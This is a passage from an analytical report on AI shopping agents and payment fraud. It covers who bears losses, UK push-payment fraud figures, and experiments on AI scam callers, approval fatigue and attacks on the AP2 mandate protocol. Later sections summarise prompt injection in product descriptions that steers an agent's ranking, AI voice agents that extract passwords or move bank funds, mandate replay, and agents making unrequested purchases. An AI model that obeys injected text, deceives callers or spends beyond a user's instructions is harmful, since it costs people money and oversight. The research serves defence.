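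The argument for holding AI providers liable is newer. At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney said that providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan similarly writes in *A view from DC* that liability under US consumer protection law extends to what autonomous agents do. Companies' terms often put the responsibility elsewhere. OpenAI's, for example, make users responsible for transactions that its agents carry out for them.

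Banks have taken the same approach towards customers who connect agents to their accounts. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state is examining whether major banks are shifting these losses unfairly. The banks can reasonably argue that they did not choose the agent and cannot see what its user told it. But a term that puts every loss on the customer would also protect a bank that ignored obvious signs of a hijacked agent, even though the bank may be the only party able to notice them in time.

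Wagman's family holiday is a good test of all these answers because it was authorised and delivered, but with the wrong weekend, a distant hotel and missing checked bags. No thief was involved, so fraud rules do not apply. Wagman names five parties who might bear the loss: the user who gave an unclear instruction, the provider whose model misread it, the merchant whose agent obtained worse terms, the platform that ranked the options, and the payment company.

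Her cheapest-prevention test gives a different answer for each mistake. If the user stated the dates, the AI provider could have prevented the wrong booking with a simple check of the dates before payment. If the user never mentioned the beach, she could have avoided the hotel problem with one sentence. The airline could have prevented the dispute about the bags by displaying its revised terms clearly, though the provider could also have programmed its agent to reject any new term the user had not seen. The payment company could have done very little about any of these mistakes because it saw only charges within the budget.

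Deciding who bears the loss case by case would often cost more than the loss itself, as with a $70 baggage fee. A workable rule would have to be cruder. For example, the provider could pay whenever a purchase contradicts a date, price, quantity or place that the user stated, and the user could bear losses that are a matter of taste. Such a rule would need a reliable record of the user's instructions, which a signed mandate could partly supply. It would also give providers a reason to ask more questions before buying, and too many questions would bring back the approval prompts that agents are meant to remove.

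A loss rule would not stop an agent from favouring someone else's interests while staying within its instructions. OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman expects that business models may change. If merchants paid for placement, the agent could choose the hotel that paid most, and the user would have no obvious mistake to complain about. Wagman therefore also wants a duty of loyalty, modelled on the disclosure and best-interest rules for brokers and financial advisers.

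Wagman doubts that companies will settle liability themselves, because "every party at the table would prefer the loss to land somewhere else". The chip card rule is a partial counterexample. The card networks imposed it without legislation, but they could do so only because banks and shops both depended on them. Visa is using similar power over agents. Goodwin reports that Visa requires companies offering agentic payments to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it and keep records. A company that complies avoids the network's fines, but its users can still sue it for exceeding their instructions.

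## What authorised push payment fraud shows about live approval

Rules that refund deceived customers are based on the idea that a person can approve a payment without freely deciding to make it. Britain has unusually detailed evidence of how often this happens because its banks have reported authorised push payment (APP) fraud in a comparable way since 2020.

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts the losses for 2025 at £576.4 million, across 248,070 cases.

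| Year | APP losses | APP cases | Unauthorised fraud losses | APP share of all losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £420.7m | 154,614 | £783.8m | 35% |
| 2021 | £583.2m | 195,996 | £730.4m | 44% |
| 2022 | £485.2m | 207,372 | £726.9m | 40% |
| 2023 | £459.7m | 232,427 | £708.7m | 39% |
| 2024 | £484.0m | 231,474 | £744.2m | 39% |
| 2025 | £576.4m | 248,070 | £703.4m | 45% |

APP fraud losses rose 19% in 2025 but stayed just below their 2021 peak. Unauthorised fraud still costs more in total, but the gap is closing. In the first half of 2026, losses were £316 million from APP fraud and £343.5 million from unauthorised fraud, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Unauthorised fraud is mostly small purchases on stolen card details, with an average loss of £184 in 2025, while the average APP case cost £2,324.

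Banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal through unauthorised fraud. UK Finance gives no equivalent figure for APP fraud, and one would be hard to produce because a customer who recognises the scam and hangs up may never tell the bank.

### What the victims thought they were paying for

The APP totals for 2021 and 2025 are almost the same, but the scams behind them changed a great deal.

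| Scam | What the victim believes | Cases, 2025 | Losses, 2021 | Losses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | They are buying real goods | 175,809 | £64.1m | £118.1m |
| Investment | They are putting money into a real fund or asset | 14,893 | £171.7m | £221.5m |
| Advance fee | A fee or deposit will release something larger | 24,080 | £32.1m | £58.4m |
| Romance | They are helping a partner, often one they met online | 6,335 | £30.9m | £39.2m |
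| Bank or police impersonation | They are protecting their money or helping an investigation | 6,016 | £137.3m | £55.5m |
| Other impersonation | They owe money to a utility, tax office or similar body | 18,435 | £77.5m | £36.9m |
| Invoice and mandate | They are paying a real bill to new bank details | 2,305 | £56.7m | £41.3m |
| CEO | Their boss has ordered the payment | 197 | £12.7m | £5.6m |

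In purchase, investment, advance fee and romance scams, the money reaches the person the victim meant to pay, but that person is a criminal. Losses from all four reached record highs in 2025. In impersonation, invoice and CEO scams, the victim means to pay someone genuine and the criminal diverts the money. Losses from these scams halved, from £284 million in 2021 to £139 million.

Banks have better tools for catching diverted payments than for catching fraudulent sellers. UK banks run a check called Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. A diverted payment will often fail this check, but a payment to a fake car dealer who uses his own account will pass.

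Purchase scams make up 71% of authorised push payment (APP) fraud cases, and they mainly show that people are poor at judging strangers online. Someone who pays £671, the average loss in a purchase scam, for a phone that never arrives has seen the right payee and the right amount and wanted to make the payment. Their live approval accurately records a decision based on a lie about the goods. A person who approved an AI agent's purchase from the same fake seller would lose the money in the same way.

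Impersonation scams test live approval more directly, because a caller often instructs the victim during the payment. The two types together cost £92.4 million in 2025, or 16% of APP losses. This underestimates losses from coached payments, since investment and romance scammers also direct their victims, over weeks or months. The average romance victim made 9.7 payments, and so had nearly ten chances to reconsider.

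Victims sent most of the money through channels where SCA applies. Mobile banking accounted for £301.8 million of the 2025 losses, three times as much as in 2020, and internet banking for £218.5 million. Victims sent another £35.8 million from branches and £20.3 million by telephone banking. UK Finance does not say how many of these payments the customer had to authenticate in full. Some probably fell under an exemption, but a first payment to a new payee normally requires full authentication.

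Sixty-six per cent of cases began online, but these accounted for only 32% of losses. Another 17% began over phone networks, by call or text, and accounted for 28% of losses.

### One victim's thirteen hours

When a fraudster coaches a customer into making a transfer, it passes the bank's checks because each check compares the payment with the customer's instruction, and the two match. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK customers and financial firms, describes one such fraud almost hour by hour in *DRN-5749922*, a decision about a man it calls Mr L.

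On 25 October 2023, Mr L received a text about a missed delivery. He followed the link and paid a small fee to rearrange it, which gave the scammers his bank information. The next day someone phoned, claimed to work for one of his banks and knew about transactions on his account. Mr L asked for proof, and the caller directed him to an online profile. The caller then said that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) would be in touch. When Mr L asked the supposed FCA official for proof, that person rang back from a number that displayed as the FCA's.

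The callers said that criminals had hacked his phone and compromised all his accounts. They warned that if he rang anyone, the call would probably go to the criminals, and that if he discussed the matter, he might lose the insurance on his money. These warnings stopped him from phoning his bank or talking to a friend, the two things most likely to have saved him. The callers kept him on the phone for most of 13 hours.

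Mr L moved money out of two banks. Some went straight to accounts the scammers controlled, and some to his own account at Revolut, an app-based payment firm. The money in his Revolut account left in twelve card payments totalling £34,743, which Revolut says he approved in its app. The first, at 4:34 p.m., was £12,937.45 to an e-commerce company. At 1:15 a.m. £8,000 went to a cryptocurrency provider. The last seven payments, totalling £10,348, went through at 3:16 the following afternoon. He believed the payments were bait to catch the fraudsters and that his money was safe in a suspense account.

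The payer was present and the credential was genuine, but he did not know what the payments were for. Under dynamic linking he should have seen the amount and the merchant each time, although seven approvals in one minute left him little time to read them.

Revolut first refused to refund the customer because he had approved the payments. It later argued that he had been so deeply under the callers' influence that no warning would have stopped him. The second argument is hard to reconcile with the first because it comes close to conceding that he was no longer making his own decisions when he approved the payments.

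The ombudsman ordered a full refund with interest. She reasoned that Revolut should have asked open questions in its chat when a nearly unused account made a five-figure payment. She also thought that Mr L, who had twice asked callers to prove who they were, would probably have answered honestly at that early stage.

### Customers who mislead their own bank

Her reasoning depends on people telling the truth when the bank asks. But criminals sometimes tell victims that their bank is involved in the fraud and coach them to lie to its staff, according to Lloyds' *The seven words that reveal you're talking to a scammer* (2026).

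In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5892698*, Co-op held two payments by Mr A and spoke to him four times. Each time he said he was paying a builder, although the bank asked him in every call whether anyone had told him to lie. In *DRN-4664246*, Mrs P kept to the scammer's cover story with branch staff. She thought that the police were listening and that she was doing her duty. Written warnings can be even less effective. In *DRN-4977342*, Miss K saw a warning to stop if she had received a call claiming to be from a financial body. She also saw that the payee's name did not match, but she often saw that with genuine companies, because of differences such as "Ltd" for "Limited".

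Disputes reach the ombudsman only when a firm and its customer cannot agree, so they probably over-represent the cases where intervention failed. Other evidence suggests that intervention often succeeds. Under the Banking Protocol, branch staff call the police when they suspect a scam. UK Finance credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million of losses in 2025, more than APP victims lost through branches that year, though the two figures may not cover the same transactions. In one case, a couple who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 returned to their branch after it demanded £15,000 more. Police arrested the roofers, who had followed the couple and were waiting outside in a van. The couple had made the earlier payments by chip and PIN, so the payments had passed two-factor authentication.

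The clerk succeeded by noticing the situation around the payment, which an approval screen does not capture. Banks are now trying to collect some of that information automatically. Under one scheme, Scams Signal, mobile networks send banks real-time signals.

### What the totals miss

UK Finance counts only cases that victims report and in which they lost money. Some victims never report, out of embarrassment or because they still believe the fraudster's story. Victims of investment and romance fraud may take years to realise they were deceived, so many of the cases logged in 2025 began earlier. The UK's refund rule also gives people a new reason to report, which may account for part of the rise.

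The figures also depend on which firms supply them. Revolut is not on UK Finance's list of contributors to the report, and the report's APP count covers bank transfers, not cards. Mr L's twelve card payments fall outside the count for both reasons.

The line between authorised and unauthorised fraud is less clear than it looks in the two columns of figures. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5830629*, Miss R gave a caller a code that let the fraudsters set up Apple Pay on their own device. Some of the disputed payments were made in person in another country while she was not there. The ombudsman still treated them all as authorised, because she had accepted that her money needed to move and had given someone else permission to move it. In a very similar trick, fraudsters persuade customers to give them one-time codes and use the codes to register digital wallets. UK Finance counts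 this as unauthorised card fraud, so an unknown part of the £594.9 million lost to such fraud in 2025 also came from deceived customers.

Many people in the industry read the two columns as one shift in criminals' methods. Jonathan Frost of BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, describes criminals as "shifting from hacking systems to manipulating people" in a statement that UK Finance (2026) published with the figures. Part of this is well supported. Remote banking fraud, in which a criminal gets into an account and transfers the money out, fell from £197.3 million in 2020 to £104.4 million in 2025, while APP losses rose by more than £150 million.

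Bank impersonation and remote banking fraud both fell. If criminals who could no longer log in had begun talking customers through the same transfers, bank impersonation should have grown as remote banking fraud shrank. The growth in authorised push payment fraud came from fake sellers and fake investments, which never needed a stolen login. Better authentication may have pushed some criminals towards deception, but the figures do not show that it pushed them towards coaching people through approvals.

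Ireland has the same SCA rules and no general refund rule for APP fraud. Its fraud losses rose by more than a quarter in 2025, to €180 million, according to Central Bank figures in The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026). The closest British equivalent, the combined total, grew by 4% to £1.28 billion. That is roughly €33 per resident in Ireland and €21 in the UK. The comparison is rough, because the two countries may not count the same things and neither total separates deceived customers from stolen cards. Still, fraud grew in both countries despite strong authentication, and Britain's refund rule is unlikely to be the whole reason for the increase there.

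All these losses come from a tiny share of payments. About one payment in 2,500 across the UK industry was fraudulent in 2025, according to Open Banking Limited (2026), the body behind the UK's standards for connecting apps to bank accounts. Even if every fraudulent payment had involved a deceived customer, a bank that treated each approval as a real decision would have been right 99.96% of the time. Approval is therefore very good evidence of a real decision for an ordinary payment, but it is nearly worthless as evidence once a criminal is on the phone with the customer.

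### Bank impersonation at a record low

Bank and police impersonation is the scam in which a caller is most likely to coach the victim through an approval, and it has declined every year since 2021.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 29,406 | 16,948 | 10,594 | 7,789 | 6,016 |
| Losses | £137.3m | £109.8m | £78.9m | £67.9m | £55.5m |

Cases fell by 80% in four years and losses by 60%, so the average loss roughly doubled, to about £9,200. The average may have risen because warnings now stop the easier frauds, and those that still succeed involve the most determined callers and the most convinced victims.

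UK Finance thinks public campaigns and warnings during payment are the likely cause of the decline. That is plausible, because customers can learn that no bank asks them to move money to a safe account, whereas there is no equally simple rule for spotting a fake investment. Confirmation of Payee probably helped too. But UK Finance offers no test that would separate these effects, and some of the fraud may have moved to forms the count does not include. Lloyds, for example, describes an 85-year-old woman who was persuaded by a supposed police officer to buy gold bars and hand them to a courier. She made eight purchases over five months and lost £188,000. Confirmation of Payee would not flag a payment to a jeweller for gold.

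The decline may also be ending. Lloyds customers reported 4% more bank and police impersonation scams in the year to June 2026 than in the year before, and 18% more in the second quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. Lloyds is only one banking group and gives no case numbers, so this is an early sign at most. Business Quarter reports that phone networks' share of APP losses across the industry also rose, to 33% in the first half of 2026.

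### What this says about AI callers

An AI caller, meaning an AI system that holds the phone conversation, seems well suited to this scam. It can follow a script and stay on the line for 13 hours, and a criminal can run many at once. If AI callers had been deceiving large numbers of British bank customers by 2025, the increase should have appeared in bank and police impersonation fraud.

The fall is therefore evidence against the idea that AI callers were already driving this kind of fraud in Britain, but it is weak evidence about how persuasive they are. UK Finance counts victims, not calls, so its figures would not show a large number of AI calls that mostly failed. Better warnings would also have reduced the success of both human and AI callers.

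Cheaper calls may also have mattered less than expected. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sponsored the UK Finance report, write in its foreword that criminal networks run compounds staffed by trafficking victims. Gangs like these already had cheap labour. They may be shorter of bank accounts to receive the money, and an AI caller does not supply those.

AI could also be contributing to the scams that grew, for example by writing messages to romance victims or producing investment adverts. Seers (2026), in *Britain's banks see fraud cases spike after refund rules take effect*, reports the view of Ruth Ray, UK Finance's director of economic crime, that AI is helping fraudsters to manipulate people. The consumer group Which? (2026) links the rise to "AI-driven scams", citing a 269% rise in fraudulent payments within the same bank and a 106% rise in international ones. But same-bank transfers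 accounted for only £9.2 million of losses, and neither kind of transfer has any particular connection with AI. Both fall outside the refund rule, which may better explain their growth.

Neither Ray nor Which? says how many cases involved AI, and the number cannot be worked out from UK Finance's figures. UK Finance classifies each fraud by scam type, payment type and channel, and separately estimates where it began, but does not classify it by the tools the criminal used. Adding a question about AI to the reporting form would be of limited help, because the victim would have to answer it, and a victim completely fooled by an AI caller would report a human caller.

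## What experiments show about coached and careless approvals

Evidence on how persuasive AI callers are has to come from experiments. Other experiments study users who approve a request without reading it properly when nobody is pressing them.

### AI callers

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested an AI caller for vishing (phishing by phone), named ViKing, on 240 people. Volunteers from an online recruitment site played the secretary of an invented company and took three calls each. Two of the calls were harmless. The other tried to get the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's password or social security number, all fictitious. The volunteers did not know that the callers were machines or that one of the calls was an attack.

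Of the 240 volunteers, 124 gave the information away. The researchers' breakdown of failed calls implies that 61% of those asked for the phone number disclosed it, and 44% of those asked for the password. The trial ran in four rounds of 60 people, with stronger warnings each time, and the share who disclosed fell from 77% to 58%, then 38% and finally 33%. Most of the improvement came once the instructions listed the kinds of information a secretary should not give out. Telling the last group that phone fraudsters had already attacked the company added little. Because each round used new volunteers, chance differences between the groups may explain some of the fall, but probably not much of it.

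The volunteers were probably easier targets than real customers, because they had nothing of their own to lose and their role was to be helpful on the phone. But ViKing also paused before replying, talked over people and gave up fairly easily when someone resisted, whereas the callers who robbed Mr L kept him on the phone for most of 13 hours. No group took the same calls from human fraudsters, so the trial cannot show whether ViKing was more or less effective than a person.

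ViKing's low price may matter more than its success rate. A call cost about 39 cents, so each disclosure cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how strongly the group had been warned. If only one call in 500 worked on real people, each success would still cost less than $200, while the average British victim of bank or police impersonation loses about £9,200. A call that ended in a payment would take longer than ViKing's two minutes and so cost more, but the gap between the cost and the victim's loss is wide.

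In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) tested whether an AI agent could carry out the theft itself. Their agent could talk and use a web browser during the same call. They tried five scams five times each on real websites, with a researcher playing a gullible victim, and 36% of the attempts succeeded. Only one of the five bank transfers worked. The agent logged in to a Bank of America account with details the "victim" gave it, asked for the one-time code and moved real money in about three minutes.

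The victim was designed to believe everything, so the experiment did not test persuasion. It tested unauthorised fraud, because the agent made the transfer, and a passkey would have blocked this version.

Both systems ran on OpenAI models that newer ones have surpassed several times, so their failure rates are out of date. Many of the failures in Fang and colleagues' trial were transcription errors, and ViKing's most obvious faults were delays and interruptions. Better speech models should reduce all of these.

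*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compared an AI agent with human operators, which the 2024 trials did not do, though it used chat instead of phone calls. Over seven days, the AI and the operators held the kind of conversations that romance scammers use to build trust. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with a task it set them, compared with 18% for the human operators. This is the strongest sign so far that an AI system can outdo a person at the slow, trust-building part of a scam. However, carrying out a task for a chat partner is quite different from approving a payment in a banking app that shows a warning.

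People also seem unable to tell AI voices from human ones. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 Americans 16 recordings, each of the first 10 to 15 seconds of a scam call. AI voices spoke half of them, and people read the same scripts for the other half. Listeners identified the source correctly 37.5% of the time. The paper describes this as worse than guessing, which is misleading because listeners could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong. But a separate measure, which allows for a leaning towards either answer, put their ability to tell the voices apart at about zero. The nine listeners who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes got about 40% right.

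A short recording cannot contain the awkward pauses that made ViKing sound artificial in live conversation, and 22 listeners is a small sample. Getting better at recognising synthetic voices also may not protect people much. After the researchers told ViKing's volunteers that the callers were machines, 82% said they had realised it at once or after a few exchanges, though some of that may be hindsight. Half of the volunteers had still disclosed the information. Many honest companies use automated voices and many fraudsters are human, so knowing that a caller is a machine is not enough to decide whether to trust it.

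No participant in these experiments completed an authenticated payment while a caller coached them. Fang and colleagues came closest, but someone was playing the victim and the agent pressed the buttons. Other phone experiments stopped earlier. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), which tested alerts that appear during a suspicious call, showed people a simulated call and asked whether they believed it was a scam, after telling them it might be one. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) reached people in a more natural setting, but went only as far as the listener pressing a key to continue.

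Researchers have good reason to stop there, because a full test could mean frightening people into sending money. Most of the evidence that coaching defeats a bank's checks therefore still comes from real victims such as Mr L, and no controlled comparison has shown whether an AI caller would have been as effective.

### Noticing a changed amount or payee

Dynamic linking shows the payer the amount and payee on the assumption that she will notice if either is wrong. Experiments give mixed support for this assumption.

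*Hacking in the Blind* (2016) describes an online experiment in which 987 people used a simulated control screen for safety-critical equipment. Software altered the values on the screen, in some cases just before the participant confirmed them. No participant attributed what they saw to an attack, and one reported a possible bug. People are used to software errors, so even someone who sees a number jump may carry on. The experiment did not involve payments, and customers may watch their own money more closely than volunteers watch a simulated control.

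People did far better in *IntegriScreen* (2020), a small study in which participants copied account numbers, names and amounts into online banking forms while software tampered with some of the entries. They caught 51 of 56 alterations, but they had the correct details to hand, and a phone app checked the computer's screen and warned them when something did not match.

A person approving an AI agent's purchase usually has neither advantage. The woman with the leaking roof never typed the roofer's name and may not have seen it before the approval screen. If hidden text on a web page has made her agent swap one roofer for another, the wrong name will look as plausible as the right one. She can catch the change only by checking the payee against something she trusts, such as the quote, and she asked the agent to do that work for her.

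Clearer screens may help when a request is hard to read, as with cryptocurrency wallets, which ask their owners to sign requests that can be nearly unintelligible. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) compared an ordinary wallet display with one that explained each request in plain terms and pictures, with 64 people using each. The explanations made people better at telling risky requests from safe ones without making them needlessly cautious, and both groups judged more than 85% of the low-risk and medium-risk requests correctly. Most participants were experienced cryptocurrency users, and two-thirds had a background in IT, so ordinary shoppers might gain more from the explanations or might ignore them.

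### Warnings and ways out

Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023), in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, tested scam warnings on a much larger sample. In their experiment, 8,958 UK adults each handled three payment requests in a simulated banking app. One request was fraudulent and two were genuine, and participants had an incentive to tell them apart. The frauds were a false invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop for sale on Facebook Marketplace and a demand for unpaid tax. Different groups saw different versions of the app, including these four:

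| Version of the app | Paid the fraudulent request | Completed genuine payments |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings like those banks already used | 22% | 57% |
| The same warnings, plus prominent buttons to cancel, postpone or call the bank | 10% | 43% |
| Warnings mainly on payments that looked risky | No reliable change | 65% |
| Warnings mainly on risky payments, plus the buttons | 4% | 50% |

Messages that stressed how much the customer could lose cut fraudulent payments by only about a fifth, and the effect had worn off by the third request. The buttons kept working, perhaps because they give a doubtful customer an easy way to stop, while a warning only adds to her doubts and leaves "continue" as the obvious next step.

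The tax demand was the closest thing in the experiment to an impersonation scam, and the best version of the app cut payments on it from 17% to 3%. But nobody phoned the participants, and a live caller could explain the warning away or tell the victim which button to press.

Fraud was also far more common in the experiment than in real life. One request in three was fraudulent, compared with about one payment in 2,500 across the UK industry. If a bank gave the best version to every customer and saw the same effects, then in 2,500 payments it would prevent about 0.18 of a fraud and put off about 175 genuine payments, or nearly 1,000 for each fraud it stopped. That estimate is too pessimistic, because customers would make many of the postponed payments later, and Akesson and colleagues think that telling participants to expect fraud made them unusually wary. But it still shows why a bank cannot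 put strong warnings on every payment.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* likewise favours targeting risky payments. It adds that timing matters, because a warning on the online marketplace reaches buyers while they are still choosing, but one in the banking app comes after they have decided.

According to NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025), customers of the Australian bank abandoned A$48.5 million of payments in two months after it raised a live scam warning. Without a comparison group, it is hard to say how much of that was fraud. Some customers probably abandoned genuine purchases, and others may have paid by another route.

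Evidence on payee-name checks is more limited, and Akesson and colleagues did not test them separately. Miss K's case suggests that frequent harmless mismatches make these checks less effective.

*Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, a study of a warning that the Danish bank Spar Nord sent to clients over 40 in 2020, notes that people may disregard such a warning when a fraudster poses as the authority that issued it. A customer who moves her money to a "safe account" because a caller claimed to be her bank believes she is already following the bank's advice.

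### An agent that keeps asking

Software developers have the most experience approving an AI agent's actions one by one, because coding agents ask permission before they run commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. That figure proves little on its own, since most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval.

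An experiment in the same post gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was moving customers to the automated checker. The testers also worked in a practice environment where a bad command could do them no harm, and developers protecting their own files might do better. Even so, the decline during the session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

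Reports from real use show similar problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, in 31 the request had not made clear what the command would do, and some involved both. Unclear requests are common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that most products show only the raw command on a single line, while some ask little more than "Allow this action?", which leaves the user "essentially guessing".

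A purchase is easier to understand than a line of code, so shoppers might do better than developers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 Americans who do not work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 attempted actions, including two small purchases, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. For another, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. The last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

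| | User decides every action | AI model refers doubtful actions | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approved unrequested $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Approved unrequested $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Approved unrequested actions overall | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The percentages cover only the requests that people saw, so the last column excludes anyone whose rules had already resolved the request. People who decided on every action themselves spent about eight seconds on each.

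The lounge pass was the agent's idea, and about a third of the people who saw every request agreed to pay for it. Approving it is not necessarily a mistake, because the request described the purchase in plain language and a traveller may like the idea. But an approval screen meant as a safeguard can also work as a sales pitch, which matters if merchants ever pay for an agent's recommendations.

### Would rarer and better requests work?

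Defenders of live approval can reasonably argue that these experiments show a problem with bad requests, not with live approval itself, and that fewer, clearer requests would get more attention. Some evidence supports them. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms a person can judge, though users may also reject a plan simply to improve it. Akesson and colleagues got their best results by combining targeted warnings with an easy way to stop. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests telling users whether an action can be undone and saving the strongest warnings for actions that cannot.

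Someone who confirms three purchases a week in ChatGPT Wallet also gets far fewer requests than a developer answering the fiftieth of the afternoon, so the 5% refusal rate should not be assumed to apply to the shopper.

Yan's results are the main reason to doubt that showing people fewer approval requests is enough to make them careful. The AI model cut the number of requests from 18 to 10, and seven of those ten were for actions the user had not asked for, so a careful user should have refused most of them. People who saw only the ten requests still approved 46% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than people who saw all 18. The sample was small, and Yan added some people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but nothing in the results suggests that seeing fewer requests made anyone more careful.

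*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion using simulated approvers who become more likely to say yes with each request. Reducing the number of requests helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered, a result that depends on the assumed rate of fatigue. Regardless of that rate, an attacker who split a payment into small pieces succeeded every time when the rules had no limit on the running total, and never when they had one.

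Someone then has to decide which purchases matter, and AI agents are poorly suited to do it. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked 15 people to judge shopping and hotel-booking cases for an imagined customer, deciding each time whether the agent should buy, ask first or not buy. Sixteen AI models given the same cases often went ahead when people wanted the agent to ask first, even when the models had noted that important product information was missing. A simple program that learned from a person's own answers did better. After 30 to 40 examples, it typically predicted 79% of the remaining answers correctly, though what it learned about clothes did not carry over to hotels.

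Both studies also suggest that people would choose to be asked often. "Confirm first" was the most common judgment in Shimizu and colleagues' study, and 31 of the 35 people who wrote rules for Yan's agent chose "ask" for spending money. If agents respect that preference, requests will be frequent again, and users will probably read them less.

Design can therefore reduce careless approval, though some people will still approve things they did not ask for.

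Coached approval differs from careless approval because the victim may be paying close attention. A rarer or clearer screen will help her only if it contradicts the caller's story in a way he hasn't already explained away. The postpone button is more promising because it would give her time to talk to somebody else. But a caller who can talk her through a payment can also tell her not to postpone it, so the bank would have to impose the delay.

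## Whether a signed mandate carries what the user wanted

When a user signs a payment mandate, she approves limits on what an agent can buy, but she has usually not chosen a product. An AI model chooses it later, after reading pages that sellers wrote. Supporters of signed mandates still treat her approval of the limits as evidence that she wanted whatever the agent buys within them.

AP2 assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so pages containing injected text may well mislead the agent. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* lists two protections for cases where this leads to a malicious product or a poor purchase. The merchant's signature stops anyone from altering the offer, and the limits in the mandate keep the worst outcome "strictly bounded", but neither improves the agent's choice.

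AP2 also lets developers decide how an agent works out what the user wants before drafting the mandate. The draft can therefore be wrong before she signs it, and the purchase can be wrong afterwards. Researchers have attacked both stages.

### Attacks on the first version

Debi, Zhu and Gupta published the first prompt injection attacks on AP2 in *Whispers of Wealth* (January 2026). They built a shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran AP2 version 0.1 with the user present to approve each step. The user always asked for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten trials, a malicious merchant had hidden an instruction in a product description telling the agent to favour that product. The agent ranked it first every time, and in six trials the product clearly conflicted with the request. In ten trials without the instruction, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first.

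In ten more trials, the user was the attacker and tried to persuade the agent to fetch other customers' data. Two attempts succeeded, and three partly succeeded.

None of this broke a signature. Ten trials of one request can show that a weakness exists but not how common it is. Debi and colleagues also measured the agent's ranking, and a user who read the basket could still have refused it.

### Using a valid mandate twice

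*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, eBay, 2026) examines what can happen after the user signs a mandate. Agents retry requests that seem to have failed, run tasks in parallel and write their traffic to debugging logs. As a result, one valid mandate can reach the payment company twice, or someone who reads the logs can present it to a different merchant.

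Lan and colleagues simulated these attacks against a mock merchant. A verifier that checked only the signature and the expiry time stopped none of them. They then added two checks:

1. The verifier computes SHA-256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope) from the incoming request and compares the result with a hash in the mandate. If the merchant is different, the hashes do not match.
2. The verifier records a one-time number from each mandate and refuses any number it has already seen.

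Together the two checks stopped every attack and rejected no genuine payment. The scores of 0% and 100% were close to inevitable, since the simpler verifier had no way to catch these attacks and the added checks are exact comparisons. The useful result is that verification is fast, at about 3.8 milliseconds with 10,000 payments a second, and that both checks are necessary. The hash cannot detect a second identical request, and the one-time number cannot detect a mandate that goes to the wrong merchant first.

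The basket fingerprints and agent keys in version 0.2, which Google released two months later, stop an outsider from reusing a mandate. But a hijacked agent may be able to use its own key to sign several purchases under one open mandate, each within the limit.

If this happened to the man who authorised up to £300 for two concert tickets, his agent could buy a £290 pair three times, and he would pay £870 for six seats. Under AP2's rules, the agent must not sign another purchase until it has a receipt rejecting the previous one. The wallet company or card network may also refuse the second purchase, but AP2 does not require it to. The most he can lose is £300 multiplied by the number of purchases they let through.

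### Forty-eight threats to version 0.2

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) listed 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 in August and rated eight of them high. No complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so the researchers built their own testbed. It covered five arrangements, including a single agent on each side, a marketplace, and a platform where buyers' and sellers' agents share the same tools.

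They scored each threat by averaging two ten-point scales. One is a standard severity score for software flaws, and the other adds up ten features of AI agents, such as autonomy and tool use. They multiplied the average by 0.97 because they had demonstrations and no attacks from the real world. For text that misleads the agent before anyone signs, the calculation is:

(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2

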